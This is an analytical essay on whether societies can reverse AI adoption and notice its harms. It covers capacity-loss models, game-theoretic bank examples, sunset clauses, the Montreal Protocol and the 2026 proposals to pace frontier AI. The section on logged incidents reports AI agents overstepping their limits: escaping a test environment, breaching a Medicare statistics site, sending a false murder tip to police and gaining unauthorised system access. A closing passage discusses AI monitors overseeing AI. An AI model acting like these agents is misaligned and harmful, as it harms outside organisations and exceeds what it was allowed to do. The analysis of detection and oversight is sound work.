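$C_t$ is people's capacity to contest and change AI decisions in year $t$, and $D_t$ is the share of decisions they delegate. $u_t$ is 1 in years when they do not use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the yearly loss from delegation, $\delta$, at 8% and the loss from disuse, $\alpha$, at 9%. If people delegate everything, capacity falls by 17% a year, and only about 6% remains after 15 years. Sahoo puts the threshold at 15 to 20 years with these values, and at eight to 50 years with others.

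Sahoo finds a threshold in every version and concludes that it does not depend on the chosen values. But nothing in the equation can make $C$ rise, so even if an agency stopped using AI and trained new staff every year, its capacity would only stay where it was. The model assumes that lost capacity never returns, whereas the one by Park and colleagues includes relearning. Sahoo's verbal explanation makes the weaker claim that rebuilding would still be possible beyond the threshold, but would cost so much more than using AI that institutions would choose not to pay for it.

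Sahoo also claims that appeal procedures can speed up delegation through "legitimacy laundering". In this process, people accept an institution's decisions and let it delegate more because they see it record and review their complaints, and they don't notice that complaints almost never succeed. The paper does not test this claim, and its own simulations suggest the opposite, since standard safeguards, including ways to contest decisions, delay the threshold from about 18 years to about 25. Robodebt partly fits the claim, because people won appeals and the scheme continued. But there is little sign that those appeals made the public trust the scheme, and a legal challenge helped to end it.

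The case for permanent political lock-in thus combines arguments with assumptions:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Firms turn AI profits into political influence | Kulveit and colleagues argue this from precedents such as tobacco |
| AI can do all the work a state needs | Finnveden and colleagues assume it |
| Designers can make AI keep to fixed goals | Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is achievable, but say that nobody yet knows how |
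| One state or alliance dominates the world | MacAskill argues that explosive growth makes this fairly likely |
| Its leaders try to keep power for good | MacAskill argues this from the behaviour of past rulers |
| Lost human capacity does not return | Sahoo builds this into the equation |

### Regulating powerful industries

Optimists can reply that democracies have often regulated industries that looked unbeatable. Kulveit and colleagues use tobacco as a warning, but that industry lost many of its fights over advertising, tax and smoking in public places, despite having money, loyal customers and allies in government. Pierson accepts that governments can sometimes move a society onto a new path, as when Britain adopted metric measurements, but thinks they are less likely to do so when switching is expensive.

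The tobacco case also shows how slow a reversal can be. Researchers published strong evidence linking smoking with lung cancer in 1950, but England did not ban smoking in pubs and enclosed workplaces until 2007. Tobacco companies never replaced the doctors, officials and voters who opposed them. If AI replaced many of the people a government depends on, a campaign to reverse its adoption might have less power than the one against smoking. Governments avoid this problem if they act while they still depend on those people.

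One way to act early is a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Suppose that any bill about automated benefit decisions has a 30% chance of passing, whichever side proposes it, because so many people can block it. Without a sunset clause, opponents need to pass a bill to end the system, so it has a 70% chance of surviving. With one, supporters need to pass a bill to keep it, so its chance falls to 30%. The difficulty of passing laws normally protects an existing system, but a sunset clause makes that difficulty more likely to end it. Redden and colleagues recommend placing a similar burden on officials, who would have to show that a system is safe and effective before using it.

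Sunset clauses have a mixed record. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it did not renew the ban when it expired in 2004. In 2001 Congress set several new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but it later made most of them permanent. An expiry date can end a law that many people still want, or it can lead to little more than a routine vote.

The threat of expiry would be credible only if the benefits agency's staff could decide claims without the software. Otherwise the legislature would have to choose between renewing the system and leaving people unpaid, and it would renew. The law could require the agency to keep enough caseworkers, have them decide some claims unaided, and publish how their decisions compared with the software's before each renewal vote. The first vote should come early, while many of the old caseworkers are still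 available.

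## Reversing alone and reversing together

If the legislature ends automated decisions at the benefits agency, the agency may cost more to run than neighbouring agencies, but claimants can't take their housing claims elsewhere. A bank that went back to human lending officers could lose customers to a rival that kept AI. Whether the bank can go back therefore depends partly on what it expects the rival to do.

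### Two games

Suppose two banks serve the same region and both let AI decide who gets a loan. The AI is quick and cheap, but both banks' models make the same mistakes about small businesses, and losses on bad loans have cancelled out the savings. The table shows each bank's yearly profit in millions, listing Bank A's first. The figures are invented and do not yet include the cost of rebuilding the staff.

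| | Bank B uses people | Bank B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A uses people** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Bank A uses AI** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both banks would rather earn 6 each with people than 4 each with AI. But if B goes back to people, A earns 8 by keeping AI and 6 by going back. If B keeps AI, A earns 4 by keeping it too and 1 by going back. A does better with AI whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each bank would gain by breaking its promise even if it knew the other would keep its own.

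Now suppose a bank would earn 5 instead of 8 if it were the only one using AI, perhaps because every fraudster who knows how to fool the software would target it.

| | Bank B uses people | Bank B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A uses people** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Bank A uses AI** | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |

A now earns more by matching B, whether B goes back or keeps AI. This is an assurance game, in which each side would go back if it were sure that the other would. Once both have gone back, neither has a reason to break the agreement, so nobody needs to enforce it.

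The difficulty is that a bank which goes back by itself earns only 1. Let $p$ be the probability, in A's view, that B will go back. Going back is A's better choice when:

$$6p + 1(1-p) > 5p + 4(1-p)$$

This holds when $p$ is above 75%. If a government subsidy let a bank that went back alone earn 3 instead of 1, A would need to be only 50% sure. Protecting whoever goes first can therefore serve the same purpose as building trust.

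In the prisoner's dilemma, the banks will go back to people only if somebody changes the payoffs. Using AI earns a bank 2 more if its rival uses people and 3 more if its rival uses AI, so a fine of more than 3 for using AI would make both go back. A fine of 2.5 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If its rival went back to people, a bank would earn 5.5 by keeping AI and 6 by going back too, but if its rival kept AI, it would still earn 0.5 more by keeping AI as well. Fairly weak enforcement may therefore be enough if the banks trust each other to go back.

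The banks might be able to enforce an agreement themselves. If A breaks it, A gains 2 in the first year. If B responds by returning to AI permanently, A loses 2 in every year after that. Keeping the agreement therefore pays as long as A values profit next year at more than half as much as the same profit this year. But this requires B to see what A is doing, which is difficult because, from outside, a lending officer who makes decisions looks much like one who approves whatever the software suggests.

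Competition law is another obstacle, because two firms that agree to give up a cheaper method can look like a cartel, and sometimes will be one. The tables include only the banks' profits, but borrowers may prefer the fast, cheap loans.

### Parents who would rather nobody used AI

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for this kind of trap among parents of teenagers. Their two main experiments, published in PNAS in 2026, covered 1,992 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each parent named the highest price they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. For one participant in 100, this price was then compared with a random sum of money. The participant received the subscription if their price was higher, and the money if the sum was higher. This rule gave parents no reason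 to overstate or understate what the subscription was worth to them.

Parents gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, the average price rose by $1.83 for every additional ten percentage points of teenagers using AI. It rose by more than 60% between the lowest and highest levels of use, or about $11 according to *AI for homework* (2026), a press release from ECONtribute, the German research cluster that took part.

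All these parents read that AI helps with writing and language tasks while students use it. About half also read about the Turkish experiment, in which pupils who had practised with a chatbot did worse without it. On average, this warning changed their view from thinking that AI improved pupils' skills to thinking that it damaged them. Of the parents who read it, 57% said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of those who did not. But they would pay only 36 cents less for the subscription than the other parents, with a 95% confidence interval from $2.55 less to $1.83 more.

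Nearly half of the parents (458 of 993) wanted a ban but let their own child use AI. When the researchers asked why, the most common answer was that the child would otherwise fall behind, though only a fifth of the 458 said this. Others allowed only limited use or use outside schoolwork, or said they could not control what their child did. ECONtribute's summary gives the share worried about falling behind as around 20% of parents, which could be read as a fifth of everyone in the study.

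The finding that warnings leave demand unchanged depends on what else parents hear. The second experiment left out the sentence about short-term benefits, and the warning then lowered the average price by about $4, nearly a fifth. Parents constantly hear about the benefits in real life, so the first experiment may be more realistic, but the second suggests that evidence of harm can reduce individual demand a little.

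Parents might also have taken other families' use as a sign that AI was good. To test this, the researchers told 674 more parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used it. The higher figure did not clearly change parents' ratings of the product or their support for a ban, so pressure to keep up seems the better explanation.

Bursztyn and colleagues say that the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but their evidence is mixed. In a follow-up with 200 parents, a majority said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if nobody else in the class did, as people would in an assurance game. The prices suggest a prisoner's dilemma instead, because extending their straight line down to zero use by other teenagers still gives about $14. Both clues are weak, because the first comes from a hypothetical question and the second from outside the range that the researchers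 tested. In an assurance game, a class could give up AI by agreement at a parents' evening, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the school would need a rule and some way to check homework.

The experiment is also better evidence about adopting more AI than about giving it up. About 94% of the teenagers in the first experiment already used AI tools, so their parents were putting a price on a better version of those tools. And nobody would lose anything by saying yes to the question about a ban.

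### Students who would pay to quit together

A study of social media put a price on going back. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students what it would take for them to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers restate the main results in *Product market traps in social media* (2026):

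| What would happen for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits and others carry on | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student quits after all other participants at the university have been asked to quit | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university quit, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Four weeks without TikTok would leave the average user $55 worse off if they quit alone, but $24 better off if other users quit too. Users' most common reason for staying on a platform they wished did not exist was fear of missing out. Students who did not use the platforms wanted them switched off even more than users did, which suggests that people's use of the platforms harms those who stay off them.

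In the middle row, students expected some of the others to leave, and about 70% of users still wanted money to quit. Knowing that others were leaving would therefore not have been enough to make most of them quit, which fits a prisoner's dilemma better than an assurance game. The test is imperfect because they knew that some people would stay.

Not every user was trapped. Choices about switching a platform off for everyone implied that 60% of TikTok users but only 46% of Instagram users would be better off without it. The order was reversed when users were asked directly, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferring a world without the platform. Students who agreed to take part may also differ from those who did not. In a late draft of the study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) report that only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started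 the Instagram one chose to enter the part about quitting. The exact sums therefore deserve less weight than the change of sign between quitting alone and quitting together.

### Does competition displace those who resist?

Firms and governments may lose much more by staying out than a student would. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist to be replaced eventually by those who do not. A company that kept people in close control of its investments and supplies would decide more slowly than one that left these decisions to AI, and could become uncompetitive even if all its managers believed in human control.

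A country or firm that restricts AI alone falls behind faster when competition is stronger. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one restricts AI and grows by 2% a year while the other does not and grows by 4%. The second economy will be 1.6 times as large as the first after 25 years and 2.6 times as large after 50. But over those 50 years, the country that restricted AI will have become 2.7 times as rich as it was. Its citizens might be content with that, unless the larger country turned its lead into military power and used it against them. A firm has less time, since customers and investors can leave within weeks.

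Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races between countries. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that if a government lets firms adopt AI carelessly, most of the resulting accidents will happen at home, so it has little to gain by being more careless than its neighbours. They compare AI with nuclear power. Although countries raced to build nuclear weapons, they did not race to build unsafe power stations, and in many countries a public backlash held the industry back.

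Narayanan and Kapoor see something similar among makers of self-driving cars. Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its licence, which helped the more careful Waymo to pull ahead. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They conclude that races may occur in particular industries and that regulators should deal with them there. They accept that in social media, by contrast, TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms.

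Germany's exit from nuclear power also shows that a country can reverse course alone. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, while neighbouring France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Germany gave up a source of low-carbon electricity, but no rival displaced it as a result. However, nuclear accidents can affect other countries. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster reached Britain, which restricted the movement and sale of sheep from some farms until 2012.

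Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to accidents caused by adopting otherwise harmless AI. They leave out military AI, which they agree is a concern, and discuss cyberattacks separately. They allow that a government in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win. In 2025 they saw no sign of this in adoption, because talk of a US-China race was about developing models. Development has since caused accidents that hurt outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

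The argument applies only partly to ordinary economic competition. A careless adopter suffers much of the harm from its own accidents, whereas a bank that adopts AI successfully harms its rival. In the first table, A's switch from people to AI cuts B's profit from 6 to 1 even though nothing goes wrong. Waymo benefited from caution because crashes alarm passengers and regulators, but a bank whose AI lends well doesn't alarm anyone.

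Kulveit and colleagues therefore have the stronger case where AI works, firms compete for the same customers, and the harm falls on people other than the firms and their customers. Their case is weaker for courts, schools and benefits agencies, which have few direct rivals. A country could keep people working in these institutions by itself if its taxpayers were willing to pay for them. Sector-by-sector figures on how often firms lose business because they keep people in charge would do more to settle the dispute than further analogies.

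### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

Countries did escape a similar trap over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Each country got the full benefit of its own CFC use but suffered only part of the damage. In the late 1970s the United States and a few others banned most CFC spray cans on their own, while other uses continued to grow.

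In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the production and use of CFCs. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to bind itself before the others.

The treaty also dealt with the temptation to stay out. From 1990 members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals. As more countries joined, those outside lost access to more of the world market. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which countries wanted to join once enough others had. The fine of 2.5 did much the same for the two banks. From 1990 richer members also paid poorer ones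 for the extra cost of switching. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol benefited from favourable circumstances. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes were being developed, and DuPont, the largest producer, had backed international limits in 1986. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

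Enforcing a coordinated reversal through trade measures would be harder for AI than it was for CFCs. An inspector can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't tell by looking at a car part whether AI designed it. Members of the Montreal Protocol had the same difficulty with electronics that were cleaned with CFCs in the factory but contained none when finished. In 1993 they decided that banning such goods was not practical, and most goods made with the help of AI likewise don't contain it. AI may also be harder to replace, because another chemical could cool a refrigerator at a modest extra cost, while the substitute for an AI system may be a department of trained people.

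Enforcement could work better where somebody already inspects the work. A banking supervisor can demand the records behind a loan and refuse a licence to foreign lenders that won't provide them. Governments can also control some of what AI needs, such as advanced chips and large data centres, though this would limit every use of AI, including harmless ones.

### The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

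There are far fewer players among the companies that build the most advanced models. On 28 July 2026, employees of these companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for help in slowing down together. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

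The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They said competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone, a situation Axios called a classic prisoner's dilemma.

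In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreements with other governments, including China's. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing.

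David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that they should "go ahead". His post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), calls OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly that sets the frontier and so needs nobody's permission to slow it. Sacks saw no reason to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel". He argued that caution was good business because a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge liability and customers already punished unpredictable models. If the companies did not slow down, he would conclude that they had wanted regulation to protect their own position. He also thought China very unlikely to join a global agreement.

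The dilemma remains with only two leading companies, since the banks' table has only two players. Two companies can watch each other more easily, but competition law might forbid an agreement between them. State lawmakers from New York and elsewhere had already urged the companies to agree on a framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wanted the companies to act together, whereas Sacks told them to act without waiting for a deal. His point about good business is stronger. If liability and lost customers make racing unprofitable, each company should slow down whatever the other does.

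What Anthropic has done since then offers a partial test. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law for frontier companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its parts:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
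- evaluators inside the companies with access like that of employees
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build the next
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

Anthropic has adopted its own wait of 14 days, which is shorter than the proposed legal one. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If each wait held up the next model by its full length, then over six generations of models Anthropic's wait would add 12 weeks and the legal one a year or more. Anthropic calls its version a first small step, so rivalry may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is what one would expect from a company that will slow down a little alone and much more if others must too.

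The cost to Anthropic appears to have been small, as its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is so short that it is almost meaningless and wants the race stopped altogether. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

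Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that deals with authoritarian governments must address the risk of secret non-compliance. Air sampling cannot detect a hidden training run. Evaluators inside the companies could check for cheating at firms that accept them, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they were promised, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect.

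### Slowing the next model and giving up the present one

None of these plans would reverse adoption. During a 90-day wait, both banks would go on lending with the models they had, and a third bank could start doing the same. Pacing requires a few companies to delay something that none of them has yet, whereas a coordinated reversal requires a great many users to give up something they already rely on.

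This can change the kind of game they are in. Suppose that both banks in the second table, where trust was enough, have since dismissed their lending officers. Rebuilding the staff would cost each of them 1.5 a year over the following years. If both go back, each now earns 4.5 instead of 6. A bank that keeps AI while the other goes back still earns 5, so it no longer wants to follow. If neither goes back, each earns 4, and a bank that went back alone would lose 0.5.

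Both banks would still rather give up AI together, for a payoff of 4.5 each, than both keep it, for a payoff of 4. But each now does better by keeping AI whatever the other does, so the cost of reversal has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting each other would have been enough to keep the banks from adopting AI, but they would now need a regulator to make them give it up.

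## Noticing that a reversal is needed

Before a regulator could make the two banks give up AI, someone would have to discover that their models were misjudging small businesses. The losses might look like bad luck or a weak economy, and both banks would then go on lending as before.

To recognize that a reversal is needed, somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, compare it with what would have happened otherwise, and get people who can act on the finding to accept it.

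The benefits agency could fail at any of them. Suppose its caseworkers used to refuse 800 valid claims a year, and the software refuses 1,000. One in ten of the people wrongly refused by a caseworker appealed, but only one in 20 appeals against the software, perhaps because an instant letter looks final. Appeals therefore fall from 80 to 50 while wrong refusals rise. If somebody notices the extra refusals, the agency may blame a new form introduced in the same year. If the agency correctly blames the software, it may attribute all 1,000 wrong refusals to the software, although going back to caseworkers would prevent only 200. And an analyst who gets all of this right may have to report the problem to the manager who bought the software.

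### Incidents that left a log

Harms should be easiest to detect when they are single events on computers that record everything. Even so, AI developers took weeks or months to find several such events in 2026.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but the company did not tell the government until September. The government's systems had not detected it. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose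 and Thomas, 2026) reports that the website held aggregate figures and no patients' medical histories.

A month after the Medicare breach, an Anthropic model was running a test on randomly selected websites when it reached one where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. It submitted a false tip, posing as someone who might know about a case, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police system flagged the tip as spam, which stopped the harm but did not alert anyone that an AI had sent the tip.

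| Incident | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August, within 54 days | 10 September, at least 29 days later | 83 days |
| Philadelphia tip, 18 July | 28 September, after 72 days | 7 October, 9 days later | 81 days |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case that took even longer to notice. In January, an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The test was supposed to be a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incident in August.

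The usual delay may be longer than these cases suggest, because incidents that nobody has found can't be included. But people would probably have noticed sooner if more had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases it covers, including the false tip, had "minimal real-world impact".

Good records made it possible to find these incidents late. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic could tell the police its model had sent the tip at 11:27 p.m. Many of the harms that worry pessimists leave no such trace. No file records when a caseworker stopped reading medical reports closely. A claimant who was wrongly refused and gave up looks the same in the agency's records as one who was rightly refused. A later search may find nothing unless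 somebody was already measuring the harm.

It does not follow that harms without a log always take longer to find. Each of the 2026 incidents was one event among a vast number of runs, whereas a loss that affects thousands of people may show up in ordinary statistics, as the fall in unaided detection did at the Polish colonoscopy centres. How soon it shows up depends on how many cases people check and whether they know where to look. A standard approximation for the number of cases needed is:

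$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the error rate before a change and $p_2$ the rate after it. Checking $n$ cases from each period gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the agency used to refuse 5% of valid claims. The software refuses half of the valid claims from people whose illnesses come and go, who make up one claimant in 50, and still refuses 5% of everyone else's. The overall rate rises only to 5.9%, and experts would have to recheck about 10,000 valid claims from each period to detect the change. If they suspected the right group and checked it separately, about a dozen valid claims from each period would be enough, though the formula is rough for such small numbers.

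### Tracing a harm to AI

The agency would then have to show that the software was responsible. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast easy cases, such as tracing a crash to a faulty vehicle, with hard ones, such as establishing how social media affects its users.

Social media is harder to study than crashes, which follow soon after the faults that cause them. A teenager who becomes unhappy over two years may also have slept badly, changed schools and used four different platforms. Unhappy teenagers may also turn to social media more, so a link between use and unhappiness does not show which came first. People who stay off a platform may still be affected by friends who use it, so it is hard to find anyone it has not affected.

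Experience helps too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people did not hold vehicle makers responsible for safety in the early decades of the car, and that society has had more than a century to work out what to expect of them. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They want governments to gather evidence early and promote transparency in new sectors.

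The same essay gives a medical example of a traceable fault. Epic, an American company that makes medical records software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly "predicting" what doctors had already worked out. Researchers could expose the failure because patients with sepsis become seriously ill whatever the software predicts.

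Banks get this kind of evidence about only some of their decisions. A bank finds out when a model approves a bad loan, because the borrower stops paying, but not when it rejects someone who would have repaid. The bank could check for such mistakes by lending to a few randomly chosen rejected applicants. If it lent to 50 and 45 repaid, it would know that the model was much too strict, though it would lose money on the other five. The benefits agency has the same problem, since no later event proves that a refused claimant was entitled to the money.

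### Developers who did not want to work without AI

Even if people know what an AI system did, they may not know whether they would have done better without it. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, has tried twice to answer this question for software development.

The first experiment, in early 2025, involved 16 developers with long experience of open-source projects. They listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A survey of them would therefore have misled their employers about whether AI was saving time.

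METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. For those ten, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

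METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because developers who expected to gain most from AI avoided the comparison. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some participants were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably played a part.

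An invented case shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI reduces five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, saving 45% of the total time. If the developer submits only the first five, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%.

After interviewing participants, METR believes that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but says the experiment is very weak evidence of how much. The study therefore gives no reason to abandon the tools. It shows how quickly a fair comparison can become difficult, since the two experiments started only about six months apart.

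The same reluctance could make dependence on AI look less serious than it is. If researchers asked caseworkers to decide claims without AI, those who had lost the most skill would have the most reason to decline, so those who took part might seem more competent than caseworkers as a whole.

Even with full participation, such an experiment would measure only how much time AI saves people now, not whether adopting it has made them faster than they were before. Suppose a task took someone ten hours before they began using AI. Two years later, it takes them ten hours with AI and 12.5 without, because they are out of practice. The experiment would correctly find that AI now saves them 20%, even though they are no faster than before they adopted it. METR's experiments could not distinguish improvements in the tools from declines in developers' unaided skills, though there is no evidence that the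 skills of the developers it studied declined.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the problem of developers withholding tasks but probably deter more people from taking part. An employer can run such comparisons more easily by making them part of the job. If the benefits agency gave a random one in 20 claims to caseworkers from the first day, it would never have to persuade anyone to go back to working unaided.

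### Nothing left to compare with

An agency without such a comparison can still look at its own past, but people's idea of what is normal changes. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this shifting baselines. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, so none of them saw the full decline. The agency could make the same mistake with figures. Suppose it wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims in the first year, and the rate rises by half a percentage point a year. An alarm set to go off when the rate rises a point above the previous year's would not go off in the ten years it takes the rate to double. If the alarm used the first year's rate instead, it would go off after two years. Old figures cost very little to keep, although they become less comparable as laws and claimants change.

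The problem is more fundamental for a whole society because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, we lack external reference points for judging how well an economy, a culture or a state serves people. We have no second world economy without AI to compare ours with. Countries that adopt AI at different speeds offer a partial comparison, but they differ in many other ways and affect each other through trade. The usual measures may not help either. In one of Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios, the economy grows rapidly and public services improve, which hides how people are losing their say in what the economy produces and what the state does.

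They propose tracking influence more directly:

| Area | What Kulveit and colleagues would track | How the figures could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; spending by AI without supervision | People might keep control as owners or voters |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content created mainly by AI; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | People might choose these things freely and be glad of them |
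| Politics | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; whether democratic methods still affect outcomes | Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI |

Most of these figures would measure how much AI does, not whether people have lost influence. A company whose AI makes 60% of its major decisions may still be firmly controlled by its owners, or no one may control it. Kulveit and colleagues say research is still needed on how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and on the thresholds beyond which the loss becomes critical. The last of their political indicators comes closest to measuring the harm itself. Researchers could regularly compare what most voters want with what governments do. But political scientists already disagree about how much influence ordinary voters have, so a gradual decline might be hard to establish.

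Kulveit and colleagues warn of harms that we cannot easily "recognize in advance". An optimist may object that no amount of good news could prove such a warning wrong. That is a fair objection to giving up a useful system because of the warning alone, but a much weaker objection to collecting these figures now. Collecting them is a much smaller burden, and nobody can go back later to measure what things were like in 2026.

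### Getting a finding accepted

A correct finding has to reach somebody with authority, and that person has to believe it. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach at 2.42 a.m. by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

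OpenAI had also waited about a month before sending the email. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better. The White House has since told AI companies to report and fix security incidents, Khaleej Times reports. Such a rule can shorten the time between discovery and notification, but not the often longer period before discovery.

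Checking a finding before acting on it is reasonable, because false alarms do harm too. But AI changes so fast that evidence may be out of date by the time it is strong enough to convince a sceptic. A manager who read METR's first result might have wanted a larger study before taking AI away from developers. By the time METR ran one, developers had better tools, and the earlier finding probably no longer applied. Suppliers can always respond to bad news by saying that it concerns last year's model. METR's experience suggests that this is sometimes true, so customers cannot dismiss the response outright, even when a supplier is using it to avoid the question.

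The benefits agency could limit such arguments by deciding in advance what would count as failure. Before buying the software, it might commit to returning a category of claims to caseworkers if experts found that the software refused more than 8% of valid ones. The supplier could still promise an improved version, but the agency would test it while caseworkers decided the claims.

Acceptance does not guarantee action, either, as the parents whom Bursztyn and colleagues warned about AI showed in the first experiment.

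### Using AI to watch AI

Optimists can reply that AI will make harm easier to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that it already helps find weaknesses in software. They argue that advances that let AI systems deceive people also improve the detection of deception, and that those who check a system have an advantage because they can examine its internals. They mention research on using language models to judge whether proposed actions are safe, and on having simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones. At the benefits agency, an AI monitor could reread every refusal overnight and sort the results by illness. It might spot the pattern of refusals in a week, without anyone guessing which group to check.

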